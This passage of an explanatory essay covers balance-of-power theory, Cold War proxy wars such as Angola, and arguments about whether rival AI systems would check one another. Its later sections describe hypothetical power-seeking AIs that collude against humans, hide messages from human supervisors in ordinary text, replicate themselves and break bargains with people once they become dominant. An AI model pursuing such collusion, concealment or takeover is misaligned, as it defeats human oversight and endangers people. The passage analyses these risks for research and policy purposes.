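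The peace was also narrower than its name suggests. American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so scholars who count China as a great power in those years do not accept that the great powers were at peace. Soviet pilots secretly flew against Americans there in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. The Soviet and American governments both knew this and kept quiet, because publicity might have pushed them into open war. Each superpower also largely stayed out of the other's region. When Soviet troops crushed a revolt in Hungary in 1956 and killed about 2,500 Hungarians, the United States did not intervene.

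### A submarine near Cuba

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found a Soviet submarine, B-59, in the Atlantic. They dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, without knowing that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost contact with Moscow, thought war might have started, and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who was on B-59 rather than one of the three other submarines in its group, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

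American naval records confirm the chase and the depth charges. The account of the argument on board comes mainly from Orlov, who recalled it some forty years later, so historians don't know how close Savitsky came to firing. Even on a cautious reading, officers who could not reach their superiors had to judge for themselves whether a world war had begun, and the leaders in Washington and Moscow did not know this was happening.

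The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence about how likely one was. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had a 64 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 45 years. At 2 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 40 per cent.

### Could the long peace be luck?

Statisticians have tried to answer a broader version of this question, using wars between states of every size. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He started from the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who argued in the 1940s that new wars break out at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law, meaning that most are fairly small and a few are enormous. Clauset found that the timing of the 95 wars fits a constant average rate, and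 that the sizes of those with more than about 7,000 deaths fit a power law. Long quiet periods are common even when the average rate is constant.

Clauset called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the deadliest quarter of wars. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, about one every six years, and ten of those began in 1914 or later. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, about one every thirteen years.

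To see whether chance could explain this drop, he simulated many alternative histories. He kept the years in which wars had started but gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list, so the risk of a large war stayed the same throughout. A period at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940 appeared in 62 per cent of these histories.

Clauset counted a quiet period wherever it fell, so 62 per cent is not the chance that the particular years from 1940 to 2003 would be so quiet. As a rougher check on those years, his averages of one new war every 1.91 years, a quarter of them large, would produce about eight large wars in 64 years. There were five, but chance could easily account for the difference.

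Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before anyone could confidently call it a real change, having earlier put the figure at 100 to 140 years in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). If the risk has not changed, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent in any century. There have been so few large wars that his test could detect only a dramatic change, so he didn't claim to have proved that the risk is the same. His data end in 2003, and Russia's war in Ukraine has since passed his threshold for a large war many times over.

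Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) reached a different conclusion from the same 95 wars in *Statistical sightings of better angels*. They modelled the whole range of battle deaths instead of concentrating on the largest wars, and concluded that the distribution probably did change, most likely in 1950. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) stresses how uncertain that date is, since 1939 and 1965 are also likely candidates. *Pi-Change* (2026), which included civil wars and other conflicts, reported changes in 1913 and 1946. However, its method favoured dates near 1914 and 1939 from the start, which weakens its evidence that the world wars were turning points.

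Even if the change around 1950 was real, it could not separate the effect of bipolarity from that of nuclear weapons, because both were new then. These studies also cover wars between any two states, so they don't test the narrower observation that the two superpowers never fought openly. Clauset suggested that the worldwide pattern might look unchanged despite peace in Europe because wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and that the causes of peace in Europe may have been related to this increase.

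### Counting the Cold War's dead

Paul Thomas Chamberlin, a historian at Columbia University, challenged the idea of a long peace in *The Cold War's Killing Fields* (2018). According to The New Rambler's *The Book of the Dead*, he counts twenty million deaths worldwide, most of them civilian, in international and civil wars in the 45 years after the Second World War. A review from NDU Press (2019) gives a figure of fourteen million, which covers only the belt of countries from Manchuria through Indochina and across Asia to the Middle East.

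According to Library Journal's review of *The Cold War's Killing Fields*, Chamberlin describes three waves of killing. The first, in East Asia after 1945, included the Chinese civil war, the Korean War and France's war in Indochina. In the second, from the mid-1960s, the worst killing was in Vietnam, Indonesia, Bangladesh and Cambodia. In the third, from the mid-1970s, it moved west to Lebanon, Afghanistan, Iran and Iraq.

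The contrast with Europe was sharpest in 1948. That summer, American and British aircraft flew food into West Berlin while Chinese communist forces besieged the Manchurian city of Changchun and starved its inhabitants. The Nation's *In the Cold War's Bloodlands* puts deaths in the siege at between 120,000 and 200,000. For the Chinese civil war as a whole, it treats 2 to 2.5 million deaths as a more reliable figure than the 5 million that Mao claimed to have killed.

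Chamberlin's total is the number of people who died in these wars, not an estimate of how many would have lived without the superpowers' rivalry. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 for its own reasons, and both superpowers gave Iraq far more help than Iran. Pakistan's army killed Bengali civilians in 1971 to stop their region from seceding, although the United States and China supported Pakistan and the Soviet Union supported India. The belt also leaves out Africa and Latin America, where foreign powers armed both sides in several wars. Measuring the rivalry's effect requires knowing how outside help changed wars that had already started.

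### Why rival patrons make civil wars longer

Noel Anderson, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, studies what he calls competitive intervention, in which one foreign state gives military help to a government in a civil war while another gives it to the rebels. In *Competitive intervention and its consequences for civil wars* (2016), he argued that these patrons often care more about not losing than about winning, an argument he developed in his book *Wars Without End*.

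Each patron wants its client to win but also wants to avoid a direct war with the other patron. If one patron gives its client enough to win, the other may send troops, and the patrons' soldiers may start fighting each other. If a patron gives nothing, its client may collapse. Both patrons therefore give only enough to prevent defeat, so neither client can win and neither is forced to settle.

Pakistan, which passed American weapons to the Afghan rebels fighting Soviet troops in the 1980s, openly followed this reasoning. Its president, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, wanted to keep the war intense without provoking a Soviet attack on his country. For years the United States supplied mostly Soviet-designed weapons so that it could deny its role, and it did not send Stinger anti-aircraft missiles until 1986.

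Aid also interferes with the bargaining that might end a war. In Fearon's account, fighting can eventually bring a settlement because it reveals which side is stronger. When both sides receive weapons from abroad, neither can tell how strong the other will be next year, and neither sees the full cost of continuing because foreign money covers part of it. The patrons may also have to agree to a settlement before their clients can make one.

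The caution that prolonged these wars came partly from nuclear weapons. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that two rivals who are confident that neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight at a lower level. The superpowers avoided fighting each other directly but thought it fairly safe to arm forces in other countries.

Lacina's (2025) review of *Wars Without End* summarises Anderson's data on foreign military help in civil conflicts, which cover weapons, money, training, intelligence and access to territory as well as troops. Between 1946 and 2009, about three-quarters of civil conflicts attracted such help, though only a minority attracted foreign troops. During the Cold War, about 40 per cent of civil wars had rival patrons on opposite sides, and in 11 per cent the United States and the Soviet Union both sent military aid at the same time. After 1990, only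 20 per cent had rival patrons.

In the Irregular Warfare Podcast episode *Competitive Intervention, Proxy War, and Military Assistance* (2026), Anderson said that competitive intervention is associated with a 50 per cent lower chance that an ongoing war will end in a given period. For example, a war with a 20 per cent chance of ending each year would last about five years on average, while one with a 10 per cent chance would last about ten. He found the same pattern during and after the Cold War, and among smaller patrons as well as great powers.

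*The Future of Sino-U.S. Proxy War* (2021) similarly notes that outside meddling tends to make civil wars longer, deadlier and more likely to start again. In its citation for a 2026 book prize, the Conflict Research Society (2026) says that Anderson links the decline of competitive intervention to shorter and fewer civil wars after the Cold War. The timing roughly fits, since Fearon (2017) found that the share of countries with a civil war peaked at nearly one in three in 1992 and has been around one in six since 2000. But United Nations peacekeeping expanded in the same years, and the Soviet collapse set off several new wars before the decline began.

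Lacina, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, points out that if a rival patron is what prevents a quick victory, wars with only one foreign patron should be the shortest. In Anderson's data, however, wars with no foreign help ended soonest, although the difference from wars with a single patron was not statistically significant. She also notes that the danger of escalation in his case studies ultimately came from tension between Washington and Moscow. Smaller rivals may have less to fear from each other, and so less reason to hold back.

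### Angola, 1975 to 2002

Angola was a Portuguese colony until 1975, and three movements had fought for its independence. The MPLA was strongest around the capital, Luanda, the FNLA in the north, and UNITA, led by Jonas Savimbi, in the centre and south. After a coup in Lisbon in 1974, Portugal decided to leave. The movements agreed in January 1975 to share power, but within months they were fighting each other.

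In Angola, the Soviet Union armed the MPLA, and the United States secretly funded its two rivals. South Africa, which ruled neighbouring Namibia and did not want a hostile government in Angola, invaded in October 1975. Cuba then sent troops, eventually about 36,000, who stopped the South Africans before they reached Luanda. In December the US Senate voted to end covert aid. South Africa withdrew in March 1976, and the MPLA formed a government that most African states recognised.

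With its rivals' foreign help mostly gone, the MPLA had nearly won. The FNLA soon collapsed, but UNITA survived in the countryside because South Africa rebuilt it, partly to punish Angola for sheltering guerrillas from Namibia. Cuban troops stayed to protect the government, and for several years neither side could defeat the other. In the early 1980s, according to Singh and Raman's *Intervention, influence, and resources*, Cuban soldiers even guarded the installations of the American company Gulf Oil, whose payments helped fund the government that UNITA was trying to overthrow.

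The US Congress lifted its ban on aid in 1985. By 1986, according to Tufts University's *Angola*, the Soviet Union and Cuba were heavily arming the government, while the United States was supplying UNITA with Stinger missiles. American aid was much smaller than Soviet aid. It helped UNITA hold its base in the south-east against government aircraft and tanks, but it was far too little for UNITA to take Luanda.

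In 1987 the government launched a large offensive towards that base, which South African troops crossed the border to defeat. The South Africans and UNITA then attacked the town of Cuito Cuanavale between January and March 1988 but could not take it. Fidel Castro sent thousands more soldiers, who advanced towards the Namibian border but stopped short of it. After a clash in June that killed a dozen South Africans and a larger number of Cuban and Angolan soldiers, both governments held back from a wider war. This is the clearest sign of Anderson's mechanism in Angola, since both armies could have escalated and chose not to.

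The two sides agreed a ceasefire in August 1988, and in December Cuba agreed to leave Angola and South Africa agreed to leave Namibia, which became independent in 1990. The Angolans kept fighting each other because Washington and Moscow went on supplying them. As the Cold War ended, the superpowers pressed their clients to negotiate, and in May 1991 the government and UNITA signed the Bicesse Accords, which provided for a ceasefire and elections.

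Savimbi lost the first round of the presidential election in September 1992, rejected the result and went back to war. The fighting that followed was worse than most of Angola's fighting during the Cold War. In 1993 UN officials estimated that as many as 1,000 people a day were dying, many from hunger and disease in besieged cities. UNITA paid for weapons with diamonds and the government with oil. A second agreement in 1994 also broke down. Government soldiers killed Savimbi in February 2002, and UNITA signed a ceasefire six weeks later. Common estimates put the deaths over 27 years at about half a million.

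The case supports only part of Anderson's theory. Foreign patrons kept UNITA alive after 1976, and a settlement became possible when they stopped competing. One side eventually won outright, which the patrons had prevented for fifteen years. But the war lasted another decade after they withdrew, and that decade included its deadliest years. When the patrons left, both sides had their own incomes, experienced armies, and many weapons the patrons had given them.

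Afghanistan fits the theory better, at least at first. The Soviet-backed government survived the Soviet army's withdrawal in 1989 but fell in April 1992, less than four months after Moscow's aid ended. The rebel factions that had defeated it then fought one another and destroyed much of Kabul.

### Local causes, local gains and wars under one dominant power

Many of these wars would have started without the superpowers. The Chinese communists and nationalists had fought each other since the 1920s, and Angola's movements had clashed long before Portugal left. The historian Odd Arne Westad, quoted by NDU Press, wrote that superpower plans repeatedly failed when they met "nationalism or other forms of identity politics". If he is right, rivalry better explains how long these wars lasted and how good the weapons were than why people took up arms.

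Lacina takes this objection further. Some wars may have features, such as rebels with a safe base across a border, that make them hard to end and also attract foreign patrons early on. Competitive intervention would then be more common in long wars without being the main reason they are long. Anderson checked whether patrons were joining wars that were already long, but Lacina points out that this doesn't account for hidden features present from the start. She doubts that statistics alone can fully solve the problem. Angola offers some support for her concern, because its diamonds and oil could sustain a long war with or without patrons.

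Some weaker states benefited from the rivalry. When the United States withdrew its offer to finance Egypt's Aswan Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union eventually paid for much of it. India took aid from both superpowers and joined neither alliance. Smaller allies also used the help they received for their own purposes. In the Irregular Warfare Podcast interview, Anderson mentioned that Cuba took part in wars in Ethiopia and Zaire as well as Angola, and that Libya helped rebels as far away as the Philippines and Northern Ireland. The historian Piero Gleijeses found that Castro sent troops to Angola in 1975 without first asking Moscow. These gains in independence went mainly to governments, and one government's freedom to act abroad could prolong another country's war. State deaths fell sharply in this period, but a state can survive a civil war that kills hundreds of thousands of its people.

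A single dominant power might also have fought in small countries. The United States did so repeatedly after 1991, and before 1945 the colonial empires killed large numbers of people in places where no rival was arming the resistance. Anderson's own figures also suggest that unopposed intervention does not reliably produce short wars. The harm his evidence ties specifically to rivalry is that it prolongs wars already under way. The best reason to think this harm declined when the Soviet Union collapsed is that the share of civil wars with rival patrons fell from 40 to 20 per cent. He expects the share to rise again as power spreads among more states, including regional powers that can arm a neighbour's rebels without anyone's permission.

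## The argument that rival AI systems would check one another

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect power to be spread among several AI systems, and think this would be safer for people than a single system that dominates the rest. Much like realists, they reason that rivals who all want power will stop any one of them from taking all of it. Writers have applied the idea of a balance of power to AI in two ways. In one, the rivals are states competing to build AI. In the other, they are the AI systems themselves, and humans may be only bystanders.

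### States that restrain each other over AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a balance among states. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state close to having it alone would threaten every other state, whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The others would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and no state that foresaw this would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

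A state could begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then move on to having insiders tamper with training data, launching cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally firing missiles at data centres. Burying the data centres would make them take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could sabotage them during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already deters states from bidding for dominance in AI, but that this deterrence needs upkeep. They want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of project, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections so that rivals can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

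The main criticism is that rivals may not be able to tell when a project has become dangerous. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but an AI system improves gradually, and some of the improvement comes from ideas and software, which satellites cannot photograph. A government might therefore attack a harmless project on suspicion, or wait for proof until it is too late to act. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this, since they list defining thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the problems that have no neat technical solution.

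The comparison with nuclear weapons is also loose. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to strike back after an attack, but in the AI case it threatens to strike first because it expects to be much weaker later. This is the motive for preventive war, and Powell's work on commitment problems suggests that it is hard to remove when the coming shift in power is large and fast.

If this deterrence worked, it would restrain governments, which have human leaders and populations to protect. The argument that AI systems would restrain each other cannot rely on such leaders or populations.

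### One AI in ten

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set out the most explicit version of that argument. They consider artificial general intelligences that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. Their "polarity problem" is the question of whether one such system or several will shape the future. A system is aligned if its goals agree with human interests.

Suppose each new AI has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned. If a single AI defeats all the others, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a good outcome. If a large number of AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so some powerful AIs will advocate for humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would be more likely to survive in the second case. Even if most of the AIs were misaligned, humans might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

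If each AI independently has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 65 per cent with ten AIs (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and over 99 per cent with fifty. But companies train their systems in similar ways on similar data. If a flaw in one system is usually present in all of them, adding more AIs raises this probability much less. In the extreme case, either all are aligned or none is, and the probability stays at one in ten however many AIs there are.

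The argument also depends on a minority of advocates being enough to protect people. A guaranteed tenth of all power is the same share, on average, as a one-in-ten chance of holding all of it. The guaranteed tenth is much better if people need only a small share of the world's resources to live well and their advocates can defend that share, but much worse if those who hold the other nine-tenths can overrule them.

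Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are tentative about their conclusion. They warn that AIs might fight long and futile wars in which humanity becomes a "civilian casualty", even if many of the AIs are aligned. They accept that if such wars were likely enough, people might be safer gambling once on a single AI.

### When one AI can disable the others

Most of the paper concerns which outcome is more likely. In the simplest model, two AIs are created one after the other. Each needs the same amount of time, called takeoff, before it can attack or defend. An attack permanently disables a rival that has not yet completed a defence, and always fails against one that has.

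The first AI can attack once its takeoff and attack time have passed. The second is safe after the lag between the two, its own takeoff and its defence time. Takeoff appears in both sums and cancels out, so one AI dominates when

attack time < lag + defence time.

To protect itself, the second AI therefore has to defend faster than the first attacks, by more than the lag.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as normally distributed. Their two numerical examples use the following average times, which can be in any unit, such as days.

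| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Lag + defence − attack | Chance that one AI dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 57 | almost 100 per cent |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | −12 | about 0.3 per cent |

In the first example, the standard deviations are 3 for the lag and 1 for each of the other times, which combine to about 3.3. The average margin of 57 is about 17 standard deviations above zero, so the second AI has practically no chance. In the second example, the standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1, which combine to about 4.4. The average margin is 2.75 standard deviations below zero, so the first AI almost never attacks in time.

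The result is very sensitive to the lag. If the lag in the second example were 27 instead of 15, the chance that one AI dominates would be 50 per cent. At 36 it would be about 98 per cent. A difference of a few weeks could decide whether there is any balance, and nobody can estimate a future lag that closely.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the lag and the defence time would each probably be longer than the attack time, and that either would be enough for the first AI to win. They rely partly on research into computer security. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in a system with a hundred, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker will get in. The defender gains the advantage only when it can find and repair nearly all the flaws. So under their model, the outcome they consider safer is the less likely one.

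One suggested way to change the odds is to limit the resources available to every AI. If an attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50 and the second AI is 51 days behind the first, the first AI wins by a day. If scarcer resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days but the second AI is safe after 126, so both survive.

In later versions of the model, the AIs choose whether to attack. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has more reason to defend, because a rival may already be preparing to strike it. More rivals also discourage attack, since an AI seeking dominance has to disable all of them. If the outcomes are independent, a 90 per cent chance of success against each of ten rivals gives only a 35 per cent chance of success against all ten.

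In Fearon's account of war, uncertainty about strength is dangerous because it prevents settlements. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, it makes attacks less likely because they assume that AIs cannot settle. They argue that a leading AI would still gain by attacking a weaker one that had made concessions, so the weaker one has no reason to make any. The model also has no alliances, and each AI protects only itself. It can show when several AIs would survive, but it does not show them balancing against a common threat.

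### More than one chance

In January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge made a broader case for taking seriously a multipolar AI world, in which several AI systems have comparable power and none can dominate the others. He calls this "AI polytheism" and the alternative "AI monotheism". He argues that designers have only one chance to align an AI that will control everything, but if there are many AIs, they can learn from the first one's faults before they build the next. Millidge doubts that researchers in 2015 could have aligned GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, without ever seeing such a system, but a few years of trial and error with earlier models produced methods that worked reasonably well.

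Companies would also have less reason to neglect safety in a race, because if they finished a few months late they would lose some customers, but not all influence over the future. A misaligned AI would be less dangerous if enough others could contain it, much as societies contain criminals. But this holds only if attack is not much easier than defence.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay connected with the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on future technologies, also warns against concentrating power. A single controlling organisation might fix one set of values permanently, attract ruthless people to its top positions and leave everyone exposed to a single failure. The essay claims that centralised government has historically gone with totalitarianism and mass killing, while dispersed institutions have served people better. This is a fair argument about governments,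 but it is weaker when applied to rivals with no government above them. King Leopold obtained the Congo from several competing powers, none of which had to answer to the people living there.

Millidge's own doubts are mostly about what competition would do to the AIs. An AI that spends part of its resources on human welfare will grow more slowly than one that spends everything on expansion. Suppose two AIs start out equal. One grows by 10 per cent a year, and the other, which sets aside a twentieth of its growth for people, grows by 9.5 per cent. After 100 years, the first is about 1.6 times as large as the second, and after 500 years nearly ten times. Waltz described similar pressure on states. Millidge also worries that the goals of AIs that keep learning from each other could drift, and that most random changes would take them further from human values.

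Defences against a hostile AI also stop an aligned AI from disabling its misaligned rivals. Millidge therefore argues only that a multipolar world is fairly likely and that people should think about how to survive in it, not that it would be safer.

Whether such a world protects humans depends on four premises. Comparable AIs must last, and they must remain rivals instead of combining against people. The harm from their rivalry must not fall mainly on humans. At least one coalition of AIs must also have a reason to want humans on its side.

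### Would comparable AIs last?

Millidge doubts that one AI could easily pull away from the others. An AI trying to do so by improving itself would have to double its abilities in much less time than its lead over the nearest competitor. He notes that training a new model commonly takes three to six months, that returns to extra computing power diminish, and that new chips and power stations can be added only as fast as people build them. The leader would then have to turn its abilities into control over its rivals before they caught up. Cyberattacks might be fast enough, but buying up the world's chips or winning political influence would probably take longer than a few months.

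If no AI wins quickly, he expects coalitions to form. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, large empires grow faster than small ones, so a lead tends to widen. But when several people play, the others see this and combine against the leader. An AI that could beat any single rival might still lose to three together.

Millidge himself raises some of the considerations that point the other way. Empires have found it hard to grow because officials pursue their own interests and messages travel slowly. AIs might have neither problem, since parts of the same system could share information at the speed of a computer network. A leading AI might therefore keep growing long after a human empire would have stalled.

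Games also make balancing look easier than it has been. Their players can see most of the map, communicate instantly and play only to win, whereas Qin's rivals were often unsure whom to resist. AIs might judge each other's strength better than the kings of ancient China did, but an AI that was gaining on its rivals would have a reason to hide it and might be good at doing so. Russia and the United States restored the balance in Europe from outside, but a worldwide contest among AIs would have no outside power to do this.

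### Would they stay rivals?

If AIs don't share human goals, they probably don't share each other's either. Some people therefore hope to play them off against one another, for example by having one AI supervise another and rewarding the supervisor for reporting misconduct. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this would fail even though the AIs feel no loyalty to each other.

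The essay gives several ways rival AI systems might come to cooperate. Very capable AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would do, and act on an agreement they never discussed. They might inspect each other's code and then build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals. They might hide messages from human supervisors in ordinary text.

The essay's main point is that strong parties that dislike each other often talk to one another far more than they talk to the weak. Its example is a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to exploit the hostility between two colonising nations by offering one of them help against the other. But the colonisers meet constantly, share a diplomatic language and soon work out what he is doing. Each can use his offer as a bargaining point with the other, and they end up settling at his expense. In the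 same way, AIs that could exchange thousands of proposals while people were still reading the first one might settle their disputes on terms that left humans out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes forecasts about AI, used colonial history to make the same point. He observed that European states were constantly at war with each other but divided much of Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully. He imagined a prophet in a Native American tribe who would have been "disastrously wrong" to expect that signing treaties and relying on the balance of power would let the tribe benefit from whatever rules kept the peace among Europeans.

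The history fits this comparison fairly well, especially in nineteenth-century Africa, but rivalry did protect some peoples for a time. Siam kept its independence between the British and French empires. In North America, the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy kept much of its land and influence for decades by staying largely neutral between Britain and France. Its bargaining position weakened sharply after France lost the Seven Years' War and gave up Canada. Such protection lasted only while both rivals were present and could not reach an agreement at the weaker party's expense.

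A reply posted beneath the essay draws a more hopeful comparison with the Second World War. It suggests that AIs at least partly aligned with humans could form a coalition around what they have in common, as the Allies did around democracy. Misaligned AIs would form an opposing coalition out of necessity and would probably turn on each other if they won. But the Soviet Union was one of the Allies, so hostility to Germany held that coalition together more than democracy did. A shared attachment to human welfare might be a good basis for an alliance, but it does not guarantee that the alliance would be stronger than its opponents.

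Whether AIs could make binding agreements matters more than whether they would be hostile. If they can't trust each other, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume, they are unlikely to collude, but war between them is a serious danger. If they can, they may avoid war but also agree on how to divide what humans own. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes programs that can read each other's code as a promising way out of situations where each party's self-interest harms the group. *A Common-Sense Case* predicts that AIs would use the same ability to make treaties without humans. Reliable agreements among the strong would remove one of the weak party's main protections, as in Wagner's model of rival states.

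People might try to join the agreements, but *A Common-Sense Case* argues that if humans knew how to check what an AI really wanted, they could simply have built an aligned one. This probably goes too far, since an inspection could catch a broken promise without proving everything about an AI's goals. But humans would still be the party least able to verify what the others were doing.

### Rivals that can copy themselves

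Comparing AIs with Madison's branches of government raises another difficulty. In an online discussion of a proposal to govern AIs through checks and balances, one critic argued that Madison's scheme works because individual people are limited. Someone who wants great power has to recruit others, and rivals can notice and resist a growing organisation. An AI could copy itself, coordinate the copies and operate any number of machines, so its rivals would have to detect every attempt to expand, even in places nobody was watching.

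One reply in the discussion was that perfectly synchronised copies are really one system with more points for an enemy to attack, while copies with different experiences will begin to differ, and each new one could betray others it knows well. This may limit how far an AI would want to spread. But if training kept the copies' goals the same, their separate experiences might give them little reason to betray each other.

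An AI also needs chips and electricity to run copies of itself, and people can count chips and measure electricity more easily than they can count copies. A limit on each AI's computing power would partly restrain copying, much as a constitution's fixed offices prevent a president from appointing a second president. But someone would have to set the limit and enforce it against every AI, and rivalry alone does not create anyone with the power to do this.

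Madison hoped that a great variety of interests would prevent an oppressive majority. This argument has a similar weakness when applied to AIs, because a thousand copies of one model might amount to a single interest, and a population of AIs that looked diverse could contain only a handful of factions.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, borrow more of Madison's setting. They propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and businesses, and they want laws and institutions to create checks among all four. Their claim is about what AI systems do, whether or not the systems are conscious or count as persons. They say the proposal presupposes a liberal-democratic state able to distribute power. That makes it much closer to Madison's constitution than to a balance among states, and it would protect people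 only while the state could enforce its law against the AIs.

### Who would pay for the rivalry?

Like the superpowers of the Cold War, AIs that could badly damage each other might compete indirectly, through human governments, companies or armed groups. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that persistent conflict would be rare. One reason they give is that AIs might specialise and trade, and an AI that attacked and failed could lose access to what the others produced.

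Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* suggests why wars involving AIs might be less restrained than wars between states. Enemies can limit a war by sparing things that both sides have and want to protect, such as cities, civilians, prisoners and borders. Each spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, so there may be no basis for similar mutual restraint. Goldstein applies this argument to wars between AIs and humans. In a war between two AIs, the destruction of human cities might not harm anything either side valued, unless at least one of them cared about people or depended on them.

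Kokotajlo suggested a milder possibility, though with much less confidence than in his colonial comparison. He noted that industrial states, unlike many earlier societies, have rules against massacring or enslaving defeated peoples, and he thought conflicts among AIs might become gentler still. They might consist mostly of manoeuvres, propaganda and hacking, and might destroy very little property. The loser might give up some influence but survive.

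Even if rival AIs kept the peace, humans could still suffer, as Africans did when Europeans divided the continent with little fighting among themselves. Millidge points out that AIs in a stalemate could agree to divide the universe in proportion to their power, which would be compensation on a vast scale. Such a bargain could work well for humans if their advocates held a secure share, but otherwise the AIs would also be dividing the land, energy and minerals that people depend on.

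### Would any coalition need humans?

Under Niou and Ordeshook's test, a state is essential if some winning coalition would lose without it. Suppose ten AIs hold 10 units of power each and humans hold 1, for a total of 101. Five AIs have 50 units, just under half. With the humans they have 51 and win, but this coalition would lose if any member left, so humans are essential and survive.

If one AI is removed, the total falls to 91 units and a coalition needs more than 45.5 to win. Five AIs have 50 and win without help, while four AIs and the humans have only 41. The humans are therefore inessential, and the AIs can safely divide the humans' resources, even though the humans have as many units as before and their share of the total has risen slightly, from 0.99 to 1.10 per cent.

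Humans could also lose this protection if one AI became slightly stronger. If one of the ten AIs grows from 10 units to 12, the total is 103 and a coalition needs more than 51.5. Five AIs that include the stronger one have 52 and don't need humans, while five of the others have only 51 even with human help. Humans might not notice such a small change or be able to prevent it.

This arithmetic can support only weak conclusions. No one can measure the power of an AI in units or express human power on the same scale. The model's simplifications, such as wars in which the winners lose nothing, are no more realistic for AIs than for states. The result also depends on whether the number of AIs is odd or even, which would hardly matter in any real contest. The example is useful mainly as a warning that a weak party may be safe for reasons unrelated to its own strength or anyone's goodwill.

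Humans could be valuable to AIs in ways the model leaves out. AI systems run on computers, power grids and chip factories that people build and maintain. An AI that turned against humans would first have to build machines to do that work, and rivals might exploit the delay. This is a reasonable argument that AIs would need human cooperation for some time, although capable robots would weaken it.

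Needing people does not stop the powerful from abusing them, as Leopold's officials did when they terrorised the Congolese workers they needed. Goldstein also identifies a commitment problem, which is that an AI whose power is growing cannot easily bind itself to honour a bargain it made when it was weaker. It might promise humans a large share of the gains in return for their help against its rivals, then have no reason to keep its promise once it had won. Prussia similarly abandoned its alliance with Poland once it had more to gain from Russia.

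## Experiments with AI agents as rivals

Researchers have begun to let language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play rivals in games and simulated crises, though nobody can yet observe a contest between AI systems powerful enough to dominate the world. A researcher describes the rules and the situation in words, and the model replies with a move and usually some reasons for it. Most of the experiments test whether models fight, and fewer let them form alliances, which any test of balancing requires.

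### A game with two moves

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave four models a simple repeated game. In each period, all players choose at once whether to attack or do nothing. Any attack ends the game. A player does best if it attacks a rival that does nothing, next best if nobody attacks, worse if both attack, and worst if it does nothing while its rival attacks. Chupilkin stopped any game still running after ten periods but told the players only that the number of periods was unknown.

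He then changed one feature at a time, adding a third player, announcing that the game would last exactly ten periods, or letting the two players write messages that both could read in later periods. Each model played 20 games under each condition, apparently against copies of itself, for 320 games in all. The table gives the percentage that ended in war. The rates for single models are calculated from other figures that Chupilkin reports.

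| Model | Two players | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini (Google) | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

When the players knew that the tenth period was the last, they often reasoned backwards from it. In the tenth period no future peace is left to protect, so both players will attack. That removes the reason for restraint in the ninth, and so on back to the first. War broke out in the first period in 60 of these 80 games. Rival states rarely know when their rivalry will end, so this result matters mostly for AI systems that work to fixed deadlines.

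Messages reduced war, and nearly all of the difference appeared in the first period, when 51 of the basic games and 33 of the games with messages ended in war. Players could read a message only in the period after it was sent, so promises probably didn't cause the difference. Knowing that they could talk seems to have made the models more willing to begin peacefully. Some GPT-5 players proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it one turn ahead, but nothing could enforce this.

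### Why three players fought more often than two

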